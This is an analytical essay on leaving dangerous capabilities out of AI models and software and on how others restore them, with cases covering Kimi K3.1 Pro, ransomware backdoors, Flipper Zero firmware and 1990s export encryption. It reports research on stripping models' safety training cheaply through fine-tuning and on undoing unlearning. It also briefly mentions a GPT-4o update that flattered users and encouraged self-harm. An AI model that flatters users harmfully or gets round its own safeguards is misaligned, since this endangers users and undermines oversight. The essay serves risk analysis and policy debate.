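# Leaving dangerous capabilities out of software and AI models, and how often others add them back

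## What it means to leave a capability out, and how to judge the result

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model that it would soon let anyone download, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The model solved 81.0% of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test, and a similar version trained with that material solved 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

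Capability omission means deliberately releasing a tool or model without a capability that its maker could have included, in order to reduce misuse. The practice is older than language models. Security software developers have left attack features out of their programs, and in the 1990s American companies sold weakened encryption abroad. Makers of any dual-use product, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful uses, may be tempted to omit something. For example, a program that finds holes in a network is equally useful to the network's owner and to an intruder. But other people often want the missing capability and some of them add it back, so whether an omission was worth making depends largely on how hard it is to reverse.

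### Weights, training and who holds the model

A language model is a very long calculation that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them. Software sets the weights during training. It gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

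Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, according to research reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and outsiders use it to change a model they have downloaded.

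Developers choose whether users can download a model. Users of a hosted model send text to the developer's servers and get text back, but never hold the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues compare two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, because copies were already on other people's machines.

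### What omission is not

Leaving a capability out is one of several ways to limit misuse, and the others fail for different reasons. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, categorizes limits on capability separately from training a model to behave well, detecting and blocking misuse, and controlling access.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights. A filter is a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Users can't disable the filter on a hosted service, but they can run an open-weight model without one. Access limits, such as identity checks, determine who may use a capability that the product still has. Anyone who gets past these safeguards can use the full capability, whereas a capability that was successfully left out is absent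 or at least weaker.

A model's willingness to attempt a dangerous task does not always match its skill at it. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the results. K3 was significantly worse than the newest frontier models at developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws), but its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. Many hosted models, by contrast, are highly skilled but frequently refuse. A test that recorded only whether a model produced a working attack would not distinguish lack of skill from refusal.

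### Four places where something can go missing

In ordinary software, a developer leaves a capability out by never writing the function for it, or by deleting that function before release. If the source code is public, other programmers can write the missing function and publish a fork, a separately maintained copy of the program. The obstacle is the labour and knowledge needed to write the function, which may be an afternoon's work or a research project.

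Developers leave a capability out of a model by controlling what it learns, because a model has no feature list to edit. Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject before training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, calls this one of the most durable defences available because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. The guide also says filtering is limited because a model that knows nothing about a subject may still reason well about a textbook chapter that the user pastes in or a search tool fetches.

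In unlearning, the developer changes the weights of a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or skills. A developer who discovers a problem late can then avoid repeating pretraining, which is by far the most expensive stage. But Casper and colleagues found that outside testers have generally undone the best unlearning methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustment to the weights.

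The last place to leave a capability out is the release. A maker can finish a full product and keep it from the public, or publish a weaker version and hold back the stronger one. This can be hard to distinguish from limiting access, especially when the release is staged. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only at the end, so the public lacked the capability at first but eventually got it. Withholding therefore has its own measure, the head start, which is the time between withholding a capability and a comparable one becoming publicly available.

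### Putting it back, building it anew, or switching off a refusal

Restoration means changing a released tool or model to add back the omitted capability. Re-creation means building the capability independently of the original product. Refusal removal makes a model answer requests that its developer trained it to decline, but adds no knowledge or skill. Writers often cite evidence about one of these in arguments about another, which usually causes a large error.

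The best-known price in the field is for removing refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The model had already absorbed its knowledge in pretraining, and the $200 bought access to it. We can therefore infer almost nothing from this figure about the cost of teaching a subject to a model that never read about it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a case in which ten training examples and less than $0.20, spent through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. It argues that restricting downloads leaves this weakness in place, since hosted models share it. That is a fair point about refusals, but it doesn't apply to omitted knowledge, because ten examples can change whether a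 model answers but are too few to teach it a whole discipline.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and then tried to teach it to the models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences that developers add after training can withstand.

If a rival lab re-creates a withheld skill and publishes the model, the head start is over, but this doesn't show whether the skill would be easy to restore to the original model. Even a model that resists every attempt at restoration may protect nobody if another model with the same skill is free to download.

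Unlearning makes the categories harder to keep apart, because it is often unclear whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. Researchers can check by fine-tuning the model on text unrelated to the missing subject. If the knowledge comes back, the new text cannot have supplied it, so it must have remained in the weights. Tse and colleagues report that as few as ten unrelated examples have broken leading unlearning methods in this way. In such cases, the fine-tuning was closer to removing a refusal than to restoring a missing capability.

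### Five measures

Researchers have not agreed on a unit for tamper resistance, which is how much modification a model withstands before an omitted capability returns. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing and effort as candidates. Five simpler measures allow comparison between a radio tool and a language model.

**Money** covers computing, equipment and data. The number of training steps or tokens is a poor guide to cost, because a step on a model with trillions of weights costs far more than a step on a small one. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

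**Skill** is what someone has to know to restore the capability. Tse and colleagues sort people into four levels. Ordinary users change no weights and rely on ready-made tools. Skilled developers fine-tune with public software on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build systems around it. Well-resourced actors have data, expertise and computing comparable to the original developer's. Skill also includes being able to get the right material. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the training data for a dangerous subject is itself a serious obstacle. If that data is scarce, a low computing bill makes restoring the capability look easier than it is.

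**Time** can be measured as the hours of work that a restoration takes, or as the days or months from the original release until a restored or comparable version is public. If a restoration takes only a weekend but nobody does it for two years, leaving the capability out has still given two years of protection.

Measuring **how much of the capability returns** requires a comparison with the product as it would have been without the omission. Suppose a complete model scores 90 on a test, the version with the omission scores 50, and a restored version scores 80. The omission removed 40 points and the restoration recovered 30 of them, or 75%. This calculation requires the complete model's score, which developers seldom publish; Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's with-and-without comparison rare. Damage to other abilities also matters, because a model that regains one skill but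 loses its general competence is only partly restored.

The last measure is **whether one person's work serves everyone else**. It can outweigh the other four.

### Why a shared cost deters so little

In a hypothetical example, restoring a capability to a downloaded model costs $2,000, and 1,000 people want the result. One of them would pay up to $5,000, and the other 999 would pay up to $50 each.

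Suppose restoring a capability costs $2,000. If each of 1,000 people has to restore it alone and only one does, leaving it out has stopped the other 999. But if that person posts the restored copy online, the others download it for free, and all 1,000 have the capability at an average cost of $2 each. Doubling the restoration cost to $4,000 would not change who has the capability, because the one determined person would still pay and the others would still download the copy.

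A cost that every user must pay can deter more people than a larger cost that only one person must pay. Suppose running the restored model takes $100 of rented computing per person. The 999 drop out even though the copy is free, because they are willing to spend only $50 each. A $4,000 charge that falls on one person deters nobody. In general, with a restoration cost F, a running cost r and n users, each user pays F + r when working alone and F/n + r when sharing. As n grows, F/n shrinks towards zero but r stays the same.

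Tse and colleagues make the same point about their four levels of skill, noting that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. They add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. A model's size may thus deter more casual misusers than leaving out a capability does, at least until someone offers the restored model as a paid service and spreads the cost of the machines across customers as well.

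The example assumes that somebody publishes the copy, that others find and trust it, and that the work lasts. If the original maker keeps releasing better versions, the restorer has to repeat the work or let the copy become outdated, and part of F becomes recurring.

### Three views of whether it is worth doing

Even if others will eventually add a capability back, leaving it out can delay misuse and stop people who cannot restore it themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On those figures, leaving a new capability out of open-weight models would delay access to it by months rather than years, but that is long enough to fix a lot of vulnerable software. Tse and colleagues think even add-on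 filters deter some unskilled misusers, though anyone with the weights can switch a filter off. Leaving the knowledge out of the model should deter them more. All of this depends on nobody giving them a model with the capability already restored.

Sceptics expect that somebody will add back whatever a developer leaves out. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. On this view, once one capable person restores a capability, everyone can get it. This reasoning is sound where the capability is easy to restore and the result is easy to copy. It is much weaker where restoring the capability requires scarce data, or where every user must do work that no one else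 can do for them. Much of the disagreement is about which of these situations is typical, which is a factual question.

A third group objects that leaving a capability out hurts defenders more than attackers. Security researchers argued over publishing offensive tools long before language models could write code, and the same argument now applies to models. An attacker has a strong motive to restore what is missing, while a hospital's IT department, with little time and no wish to run a modified copy from a stranger, uses the product as it comes. Moonshot holds that open-weight models help more organisations to inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But tools for finding flaws also help attackers to find a way in, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes the resulting shifts between attack and defence as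 sometimes unpredictable. Developers can reduce the harm to defenders by giving vetted organisations early access, as Z.AI did for its security partners, but this does little for small organisations that nobody thought to vet.

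## Security and radio tools released with features missing

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks, and these testers need software that does what an intruder's software does. Security specialists call such programs offensive security tools. Many testers write their own and publish the source code for free. Authors who worry about misuse can limit a tool before they publish it.

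The most direct limit is to leave out the harmful part. For example, a program that demonstrates file encryption might encrypt only one test folder. An author can also include every feature but add a weakness that helps the victim, such as encryption that a specialist can break. Other authors publish a tool that works fully but leaves conspicuous traces. Mimikatz, a program for attacking Windows logins, forges login tickets that stay valid for ten years by default, a highly unusual lifetime that defenders can look for, according to ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020).

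All these limits are lines of source code, and anyone who has the code can edit them, though some edits take more knowledge than others. A beginner can delete a folder name. Removing a planted weakness requires noticing it and knowing enough cryptography to replace it with something sound. A telltale value is trivial to change, but only for someone who recognizes it as telltale. The last two kinds of limit therefore depend on going unnoticed, which is hard in a program that anyone can read. The security company Trend Micro describes an information-stealing program whose author had hidden a function that sent him a copy of everything its users stole, and somebody published a fork with that function removed.

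### Hidden Tear and EDA2

In August 2015 Utku Sen, a Turkish security researcher, published the source code of Hidden Tear, a working example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that its operator can demand payment for the key. Sen wanted students to have a real example to study. According to *Hidden Tear Ransomware Still Wreaking Havoc* (2017), he also hoped to ruin the criminals who sold ransomware to beginners. Beginners would choose his program because it was free, and their victims could recover their files because he had made the encryption breakable.

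Hidden Tear encrypted only files in a folder named "test" on the desktop, and did nothing if that folder didn't exist. Its encryption was also weak by design, so a specialist could work out the key from the time at which the program had encrypted a file.

Others removed the folder limit almost at once. An analyst at the security company Kaspersky found 24 more samples built on Sen's code, and Securelist's *Hidden tear and its spin offs* reports that one of the earliest already encrypted files across the whole desktop.

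The weak encryption lasted longer and helped victims. Linux.Encoder, which attacked Linux web servers, appeared in November 2015, and researchers at the security company Bitdefender broke all three versions that criminals released. In January 2016 Trend Micro found Cryptear.B, which demanded 2,000 Brazilian reals (about $500). The program encrypted the file containing the key and never sent the operator a copy, so a victim who paid would probably have got nothing back. Sen used the flaw he had planted to recover the key. "All my malware codes are backdoored on purpose," he said in SecurityWeek's *Encryption Flaw Used to Crack Cryptear Ransomware*, adding that he meant to reduce the risk from unskilled attackers.

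Most of the early copycats were unskilled. Several of Kaspersky's samples discarded the encryption key or sent it to a placeholder web address. None of the copycats had fixed Sen's bugs, and the samples seldom turned up in real attacks. But Yonathan Klijnsma, the researcher who gave Sen the Cryptear.B sample, saw no educational value in publishing ransomware. He also pointed out that Sen had by then publicly explained how he weakened the encryption, which showed criminals what to fix.

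Sen's second project, EDA2, had sound encryption, and he put the safeguard in the attacker's control panel instead. The program sent each victim's key to that panel, where Sen had left a backdoor so that he could fetch the keys if criminals used his code.

Criminals used EDA2 in ransomware called Magic, which appeared in January 2016. They ran the control panel on a free web-hosting service. After a complaint, the hosting company closed the account and deleted its data, including the decryption keys. Sen could no longer recover the keys through his backdoor, and the encryption was sound, so nobody could break it. "I left everything on criminal's hands," he told Softpedia. He removed EDA2 from the web, apologised, and kept the backdoor's details secret in case it could still help against other variants.

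In the Magic case, the safeguard failed without anyone restoring a missing feature or changing the attackers' code, because it depended on a server that neither Sen nor the victims controlled. Hidden Tear's flaw was more robust because the clue to the key was on the victim's disk. According to SecurityWeek's *Malware Developers Blackmail Creator of Open-Source Ransomware*, Sen thought afterwards that EDA2 should have copied the keys to a second server.

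The Magic operator had a backup of some keys, and offered to release them if Sen took down Hidden Tear and paid three bitcoins, then about $1,200. Lawrence Abrams of the help site Bleeping Computer persuaded the operator to drop the demand for money. Sen refused at first, but Softpedia's *Security researcher claims political harassment* (2016) reports that the two sides then agreed that Sen would remove Hidden Tear within three days and the operator would hand out keys for free for 15 days. According to the security company Tripwire, victims who asked got their files back.

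The withdrawal came too late to matter much. WatchGuard's *Hidden Tear* records that other people had already copied the code and put it back online, and that criminals edited out the backdoor. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Recap* describes a later variant with much stronger encryption. In 2017 Christiaan Beek, a scientist at the antivirus company McAfee, said that nearly 30% of the new ransomware McAfee discovered that June came from Hidden Tear. That figure counts new programs, not victims, so it is better evidence of how many people were modifying the code than of how much damage they did. Volunteers wrote free recovery tools for many variants, but some variants destroyed files beyond recovery.

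Sen later called the project a failure, though he claimed some success in hurting the ransomware sellers. The release could reduce the number of attacks in which victims cannot recover their files only if the share of users who left the flaw in place was larger than the share who attacked only because Hidden Tear was free. Suppose 100 attackers use the code once each. Without the release, 60 of them would have bought ransomware without the flaw, and the other 40 would not have attacked. Victims would then have been unable to recover their files in 60 attacks. With the release, that number is lower only if more than 40 of the 100 attackers leave the flaw in place.

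In Kaspersky's early samples, p was close to 1, but it fell as better programmers started using the code. Nobody has measured S or N. The calculation also favors Sen, because even a recoverable attack can shut down a business for days.

### The Flipper Zero

Unlike Hidden Tear, whose users were criminals from the start, the Flipper Zero has a much larger and mostly law-abiding group of users. It is a $199 handheld gadget that reads and sends the short-range signals of door cards, remote controls and similar devices. Its maker, Flipper Devices, intends it for security researchers who want to test such systems.

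The official firmware, the software that runs the device, transmits only on frequencies permitted in the owner's region and does not save and resend signals from rolling-code remotes. These remotes send a different code at every press, so a recording of an old press should open nothing. The door or car therefore provides part of the protection, which would remain even if the owner installed different firmware. A student blog at Canisius University makes this point about garage doors.

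Hobbyists have published firmware that lifts limits like these. One version, Unleashed, lets the device carry out more attacks on access cards and USB ports, according to 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Trade of 'Flipper Zero' Tech to Break into Cars*. 404 Media reported in August 2025 that a hacker in Russia called Daniel, who says he created Unleashed, was selling a private add-on that unlocks cars. He charged $600 for the current version or $1,000 with updates and support, and said he had about 150 customers over two years. At those prices, he would have taken in between $90,000 and $150,000.

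Building the add-on required more than deleting a restriction. Daniel had bought pieces of source code from several people. His partner, Derrow, said that some cars had no real protection, but that for other makes a developer needed inside knowledge of the manufacturer's code. The official firmware had never contained that information.

Daniel tied each copy to the serial number of one device so that customers couldn't share it and every new user had to pay him at least $600. For two years this copy protection probably did more to limit car unlocking than the maker's restrictions did. Then other hackers cracked it. When 404 Media published its report, the people with cracked copies were mostly keeping them to themselves and sending newcomers fake ones, but a source gave the reporter a working set of files. Daniel said his newest versions were still secure.

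Flipper Devices replied the next day in a blog post. It said the add-on only exploited weaknesses in an old rolling-code system, which researchers had documented in 2006, and that carmakers had since moved to better designs. It also said that opening a door does not start the engine, and that thieves use purpose-built equipment to relay the signal from the owner's key. The company claimed that a piece of wire attached to an audio socket could record the same signals.

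The company has an interest in giving this answer, but some of it has independent support. Jacobs (2025) also concluded that the add-on could unlock cars but not start them, despite the headline *This $199 Hacking Device Will Probably Let Thieves Steal Your Car*. Hyundai told 404 Media that it knew of no confirmed theft by this method. The American digital rights group EFF had earlier called the device impractical for stealing cars when it criticised a Canadian plan to ban the device. The government later softened that plan.

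The claim that only old systems are at risk is harder to accept. Daniel's list names nearly 200 models, many of them from 2025. It is a seller's list, and the only public evidence for it is Daniel's own videos and one successful vehicle test by the outlet Straight Arrow News. Still, if even one modern car on the list really opens, the company is wrong on this point. The comparison with a piece of wire also overlooks the skill involved. Recording a signal is easy, but Daniel's customers paid for the expertise needed to turn the recording into a code that opens the door. A thief can then steal a laptop from the back seat without starting the engine.

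### Which published tools criminals adopt

Each story is about one product, and journalists picked both because something had gone wrong. In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, looked more broadly at which published attack tools turned up in malware and mapped them.

Litvak explains in *The OST map* that he compiled leading open-source tools (turned their source code into runnable programs), each under many different settings, because the same source can produce different machine code. He then searched a database of millions of malware samples for matching stretches of code. This method finds copied code even inside a larger program, where a human analyst could easily miss it. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) puts the sample at 80 projects, plus 29 script-based tools for which Litvak relied on other companies' reports.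 ZDNet gives a total of 129 tools rather than 109, so the size of the sample is uncertain by about 20.

Both criminals and state hackers used the tools. They most often adopted remote access tools, which control an infected computer from a distance, and memory injection libraries, which programmers build into their own software so that it can run code inside another program. Mimikatz was the leading tool for spreading from one machine to others on the same network.

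Attackers largely ignored published tools for stealing passwords, apparently because criminal forums already offered better ones. A researcher who left password theft out of a published tool would have denied them very little. Attackers also largely ignored tools that took real understanding to use, even when the tools were clearly useful to them.

Litvak based his advice to tool authors on this second finding. He advised them to make a tool complicated to use or, if that is impossible, to fill it with odd values that make it easy to detect. The first suggestion rests on a correlation. Attackers may have passed over the complicated tools because they had less need of them, or because simpler ones worked well enough. Complexity also deters an overworked network administrator at least as much as a criminal, and it deters fewer people now that a language model can explain unfamiliar code to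 a beginner.

Odd values work against attackers who copy code carelessly. Litvak sorted the groups he studied by skill. The least skilled pasted in code they barely understood and left incriminating text in it. More capable criminals adapted what they copied, and the best groups, often state-sponsored, blended public tools into their own. But careless attackers can learn to be more careful. In *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (2020), Litvak reports seeing the developers of several malware families remove telltale text once they noticed it.

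He also found that references to open-source attack tools had risen steadily since 2015 across thousands of reports from security companies. Some of that rise could come from analysts getting better at recognising the tools, or from an increase in the number of reports.

Criminals took up a more recent tool, AdaptixC2, within about nine months of its release. It is a free framework that penetration testers use to control computers they have broken into. Its developer, known as RalfHacker, made an early version public in August 2024, according to Briefly's *Russian Ransomware Gangs Weaponize Open-Source AdaptixC2 for Advanced Attacks*. In early May 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw attackers using it on real victims' systems. The attacks may have started earlier, since researchers seldom notice the first use. Linux.Encoder appeared less than three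 months after Hidden Tear was published, so Hidden Tear's planted flaw did not visibly slow adoption, though two cases are too few for a real comparison.

By autumn 2025, attackers linked to Akira, a major ransomware operation, were using AdaptixC2 as well. Silent Push, another security company, noted that Akira had hit more than 250 organisations and taken an estimated $42 million, but those totals cover all of Akira's attacks, not only those using AdaptixC2. Silent Push also investigated RalfHacker, who describes himself as a malware developer and promotes the framework in Russian on Telegram. It judged with moderate confidence that his ties to criminal users were more than trivial, but said it lacked the evidence to establish whether he took part in their attacks. Writing in Russian and calling oneself a malware developer are weak evidence of crime, since people who simulate attacks for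 a living use the same job title.

### The dispute over publishing offensive tools

Security professionals have argued about such releases for well over a decade. Richard Bejtlich, who was chief security officer at the incident-response company Mandiant, argues against free publication in *Security community tools help intruders*. Defenders have long tried to make intrusions take more work, and developing tools used to be part of that work. A researcher who publishes a finished tool does it for the intruder. Publication also gives ordinary criminals, who will attack anyone, techniques that might otherwise have stayed with a few elite groups that attack a limited number of targets. Finally, if everybody uses the same tool, finding it on a network no longer helps to identify the intruder. Litvak told The Daily Swig that Turla, a hacking group that researchers link to the Russian state, exploited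 this by using the public tool Metasploit for first entry, so that a failed attack left only traces that could have been anyone's.

*Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) argues for publishing such tools. Organisations cannot fix weaknesses they don't know about, and free tools help them find those weaknesses. Restrictions fall hardest on those with the least money, because large companies can buy commercial tools or hire people to write their own. Well-known tools are also easier to detect, so attackers who use them instead of writing their own are more likely to be caught. Tools that are withheld or restricted may also leak. Criminals use cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool whose maker vets its buyers, and according to the essay, Mimikatz became public only after someone stole it from its author at a conference in Russia. A group called the Shadow Brokers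 even published attack tools belonging to the US National Security Agency.

These leaks show that withholding can fail, but not that it usually does, because tools that stay private go unreported. According to the same essay, most attack-testing teams keep their best tools private so that the tools keep working, which suggests that restriction often succeeds for a while.

Much of the disagreement is about what attackers would do if a given tool did not exist. Litvak's map shows that intruders of every skill level use published tools and prefer some kinds to others. Bejtlich says that most intruders now rely on them, which matches his professional experience, but the map did not measure this. Neither source can show how many break-ins would have failed without a published tool, since the attacker might have bought, stolen or written another. The benefits are even less well documented. Nobody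 has counted the weaknesses that organisations fixed because a free tool revealed them, and Litvak told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits was still missing. He doubted the value of publishing remote access tools and control frameworks, because they give an intruder nearly everything needed for the next attack.

The two camps nearly agree on one practical measure. Bejtlich thinks it is pointless to ask researchers to keep their tools private, and instead asks them to publish detection instructions with each tool. The defenders of publication already count easy detection among its advantages. Litvak's own work supports both views. In June 2020 his company searched for the code of one public memory-injection library and found many tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, that antivirus programs had almost entirely missed. Lazarus had copied the library to save some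 programming, and the copied code allowed the company to find the tools.

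## Encryption weakened for export

Sen and Flipper Devices chose what to leave out of their own products, but in the 1990s the US government made that choice for every American company that wanted to sell encryption software abroad. Governments still consider such rules (China drafted export controls on AI hacking tools in 2026). The American limits have ended, so we can measure how long they worked and which of their effects outlasted them.

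Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, so the key's length in bits (binary digits) sets an upper limit on the work needed to read the message. The government saw strong encryption as a dangerous capability because it could hide the messages of hostile states, terrorists and drug smugglers.

### The 40-bit limit

American law classed encryption as a munition, and exporters generally needed individual approval from the State Department. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on a quicker way to export products with weak encryption. The deal covered two of RSA's ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits (Diffie and Landau, 2000, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*).

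The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a review that Congress had requested, lists further conditions. Browsers and servers use a second, longer key to agree on the secret one, and the rules generally limited this second key to 512 bits. The maker also had to ensure that neither the user nor any other program could alter the encryption. Officials had evidently considered that customers might add encryption back, since they even claimed control over products that contained none but had an interface for adding it.

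The Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Diffie and Landau doubt that it pleased either side. In 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, so the encryption was too weak to protect a company's product plans. But it would still have troubled the NSA if even a few percent of the world's messages had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select messages for recording, which is too short to break a key.

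### Eight days to read one web order

The public encountered the limit in Netscape Navigator, a popular web browser. Netscape sold an American edition with 128-bit keys and gave away an export edition with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, while a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a member of an online group of privacy activists called the Cypherpunks, posted a recording of an encrypted Netscape session and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, set about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to work on it while many of his colleagues were on holiday. A user called That Whispering Wolf (1995), in *SSL message broken*, passed on his announcement to a security mailing list. The machines tried about 850,000 keys a second on average, and at that rate all 2⁴⁰ keys take

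1.1 × 10¹² ÷ 850,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days.

Doligez found the key after eight days, having tried a little more than half of the possible keys. It decrypted an order from a fictitious customer. The same machines would need about 10²⁵ years to try every 128-bit key.

Two other people, David Byers and Eric Young, had found the key about two hours earlier, and others soon broke such keys faster or with less equipment. In January 1996 a student at MIT broke one in eight days with a single $83,000 computer. The computer's manufacturer put the cost at $584 per session, whereas Netscape had estimated at least $10,000. A year later Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours on about 250 machines.

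These breaks showed that the weakened encryption left its users less secure, but they didn't give anyone stronger encryption. Doligez wrote that the export version was supposed to be weak enough for governments to break and strong enough to resist amateurs, and that it failed to resist amateurs. Any fixed key length would eventually have failed in the same way, because computing gets cheaper while the key stays the same length.

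### Strong encryption from Australia

By the time of the 1995 break, programmers outside the United States had re-created the encryption that Netscape could not export. Young, one of the two who beat Doligez, was the main author of SSLeay, a free Australian library for the same kind of secure web connection. Although RSA's two ciphers were officially trade secrets, the Council notes that both had appeared on the internet.

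Most people wanted to keep the browser they already had. Fortify for Netscape, a free program by the Australian programmer Farrell McKay, restored strong encryption to the export edition of Netscape's browser. McKay (1997) explained in *Fortify for Netscape* that the browser's encryption functions had no built-in limit on key length. The export edition used a 128-bit key but kept only 40 bits of it secret and sent the other 88 in the open. Fortify made a small number of changes to the browser so that all 128 bits stayed secret, even though the government had required that no other program be able to alter the encryption.

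A browser patched with Fortify had encryption as strong as the American edition's. McKay needed considerable skill to write the patch, but his users only had to download it and run it once. Netscape's next browser, Communicator 4, contained full-strength encryption but switched it on only for approved servers, and outside the United States only banks could get approval. Netscape had restricted access to the encryption rather than leaving it out, and Fortify removed that restriction too.

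McKay kept up with Netscape's new versions, though he had to repeat part of the work for each one because Fortify only modified versions it recognised. *Fortify for Netscape* (Webster, 1998) announced support for the 4.5 browsers in November 1998, and *Fortify avaliable for Netscape 4.7* (Jericho, 1999) reported the next update in October 1999.

McKay's documentation is dated 14 October 1997, and the government lifted the key-length limits on 14 January 2000, so foreigners could restore strong encryption for free during at least the last 27 months of the limits. They re-created strong web encryption about three years after the 1992 deal and restored it to Netscape's browser within about five years of the deal.

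Those dates show only when strong encryption became available. The best evidence of how many people had it comes from inside the United States, where the strong edition of Navigator was legal. Americans could buy the strong edition in a box or download the weak one, and the Council found that far more of them had the weak one because downloading was much more convenient. Foreigners who had to learn about Fortify, and then trust a stranger's program to modify their browser, were probably no more eager than Americans to get strong encryption.

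### What the controls bought

The government never expected to keep strong encryption from the rest of the world permanently. After talking to senior officials, the Council concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing. Intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose access to foreign communications. Fortify's existence therefore doesn't show that the policy failed.

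The Council agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies sold general software with encryption built in. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, a Commerce Department report on the controls, counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries in 1997 but maintained that American ones were generally better. The Council had looked at the brochures for some foreign products and found serious mistakes. One British program accepted a one-character key. But the Council had no reason to believe specialised American security products were any better on average.

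It is hard to tell how much the export rules reduced the use of encryption abroad. Few Americans used it either, although no law stopped them, so indifference probably explains part of the low use abroad. The Council pointed out that major powers built their own ciphers, which American export rules could not restrict. Any intelligence gains must therefore have come mostly from smaller governments, businesses and individuals who used whatever encryption came with their software.

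The size of those gains is secret. President Clinton's 1996 order on encryption exports stated that officials could not discuss the availability of foreign products in public or in court without revealing classified information. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but judged that they had prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of the policy's fifty years. By that count, the 40-bit limit dates from the decade when the policy stopped working. The NSA may also have had other ways to read encrypted traffic. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) examined leaked documents on the agency's interception of private company networks. They found the documents consistent with the agency breaking 1,024-bit key exchanges but could not rule out other methods.

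Critics argued that the controls did the most harm to people who posed no threat. Maintaining two editions of a product was expensive, so some companies sold the weak one everywhere, including in the United States. Many sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed all of its encryption code to avoid breaking the rules. This hampered its use for identity checks, which the government did not want to restrict. Intruders in China copied files from a multinational company's office where the export rules had hampered the use of encryption. Foreign competitors used the American limits in their advertising. The Council's review concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages.

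A bulk eavesdropper benefits when most people keep the default settings, even if a determined minority changes them. But when developers leave out a capability to keep it from that minority, it helps much less that most people keep the defaults.

The government loosened the limits in steps that lagged behind what the public could break. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop products with key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain the keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, and trying them all at Doligez's speed would take about 2,700 years. But in June 1997, volunteers using tens of thousands of computers broke a 56-bit key after about four months. The government dropped the key-recovery condition in September 1998. By then, Diffie and Landau write, customers around the world wanted 128-bit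 encryption.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items*, a rule of 14 January 2000, allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government users. Exporters still had to submit products for a technical review. The rule made an exception for countries the US regarded as terrorist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

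Diffie and Landau credit the loosening of export controls mainly to online commerce, which needed strong encryption. They also credit open-source software, because programmers abroad could easily add encryption to an open program that left the United States without it. A bill to loosen the controls had also passed five House committees by the time the administration gave in.

### FREAK and Logjam

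Many web servers kept a weak "export" encryption mode after the export rules ended so that old browsers could still connect. Administrators had little reason to think about it because modern browsers never requested it.

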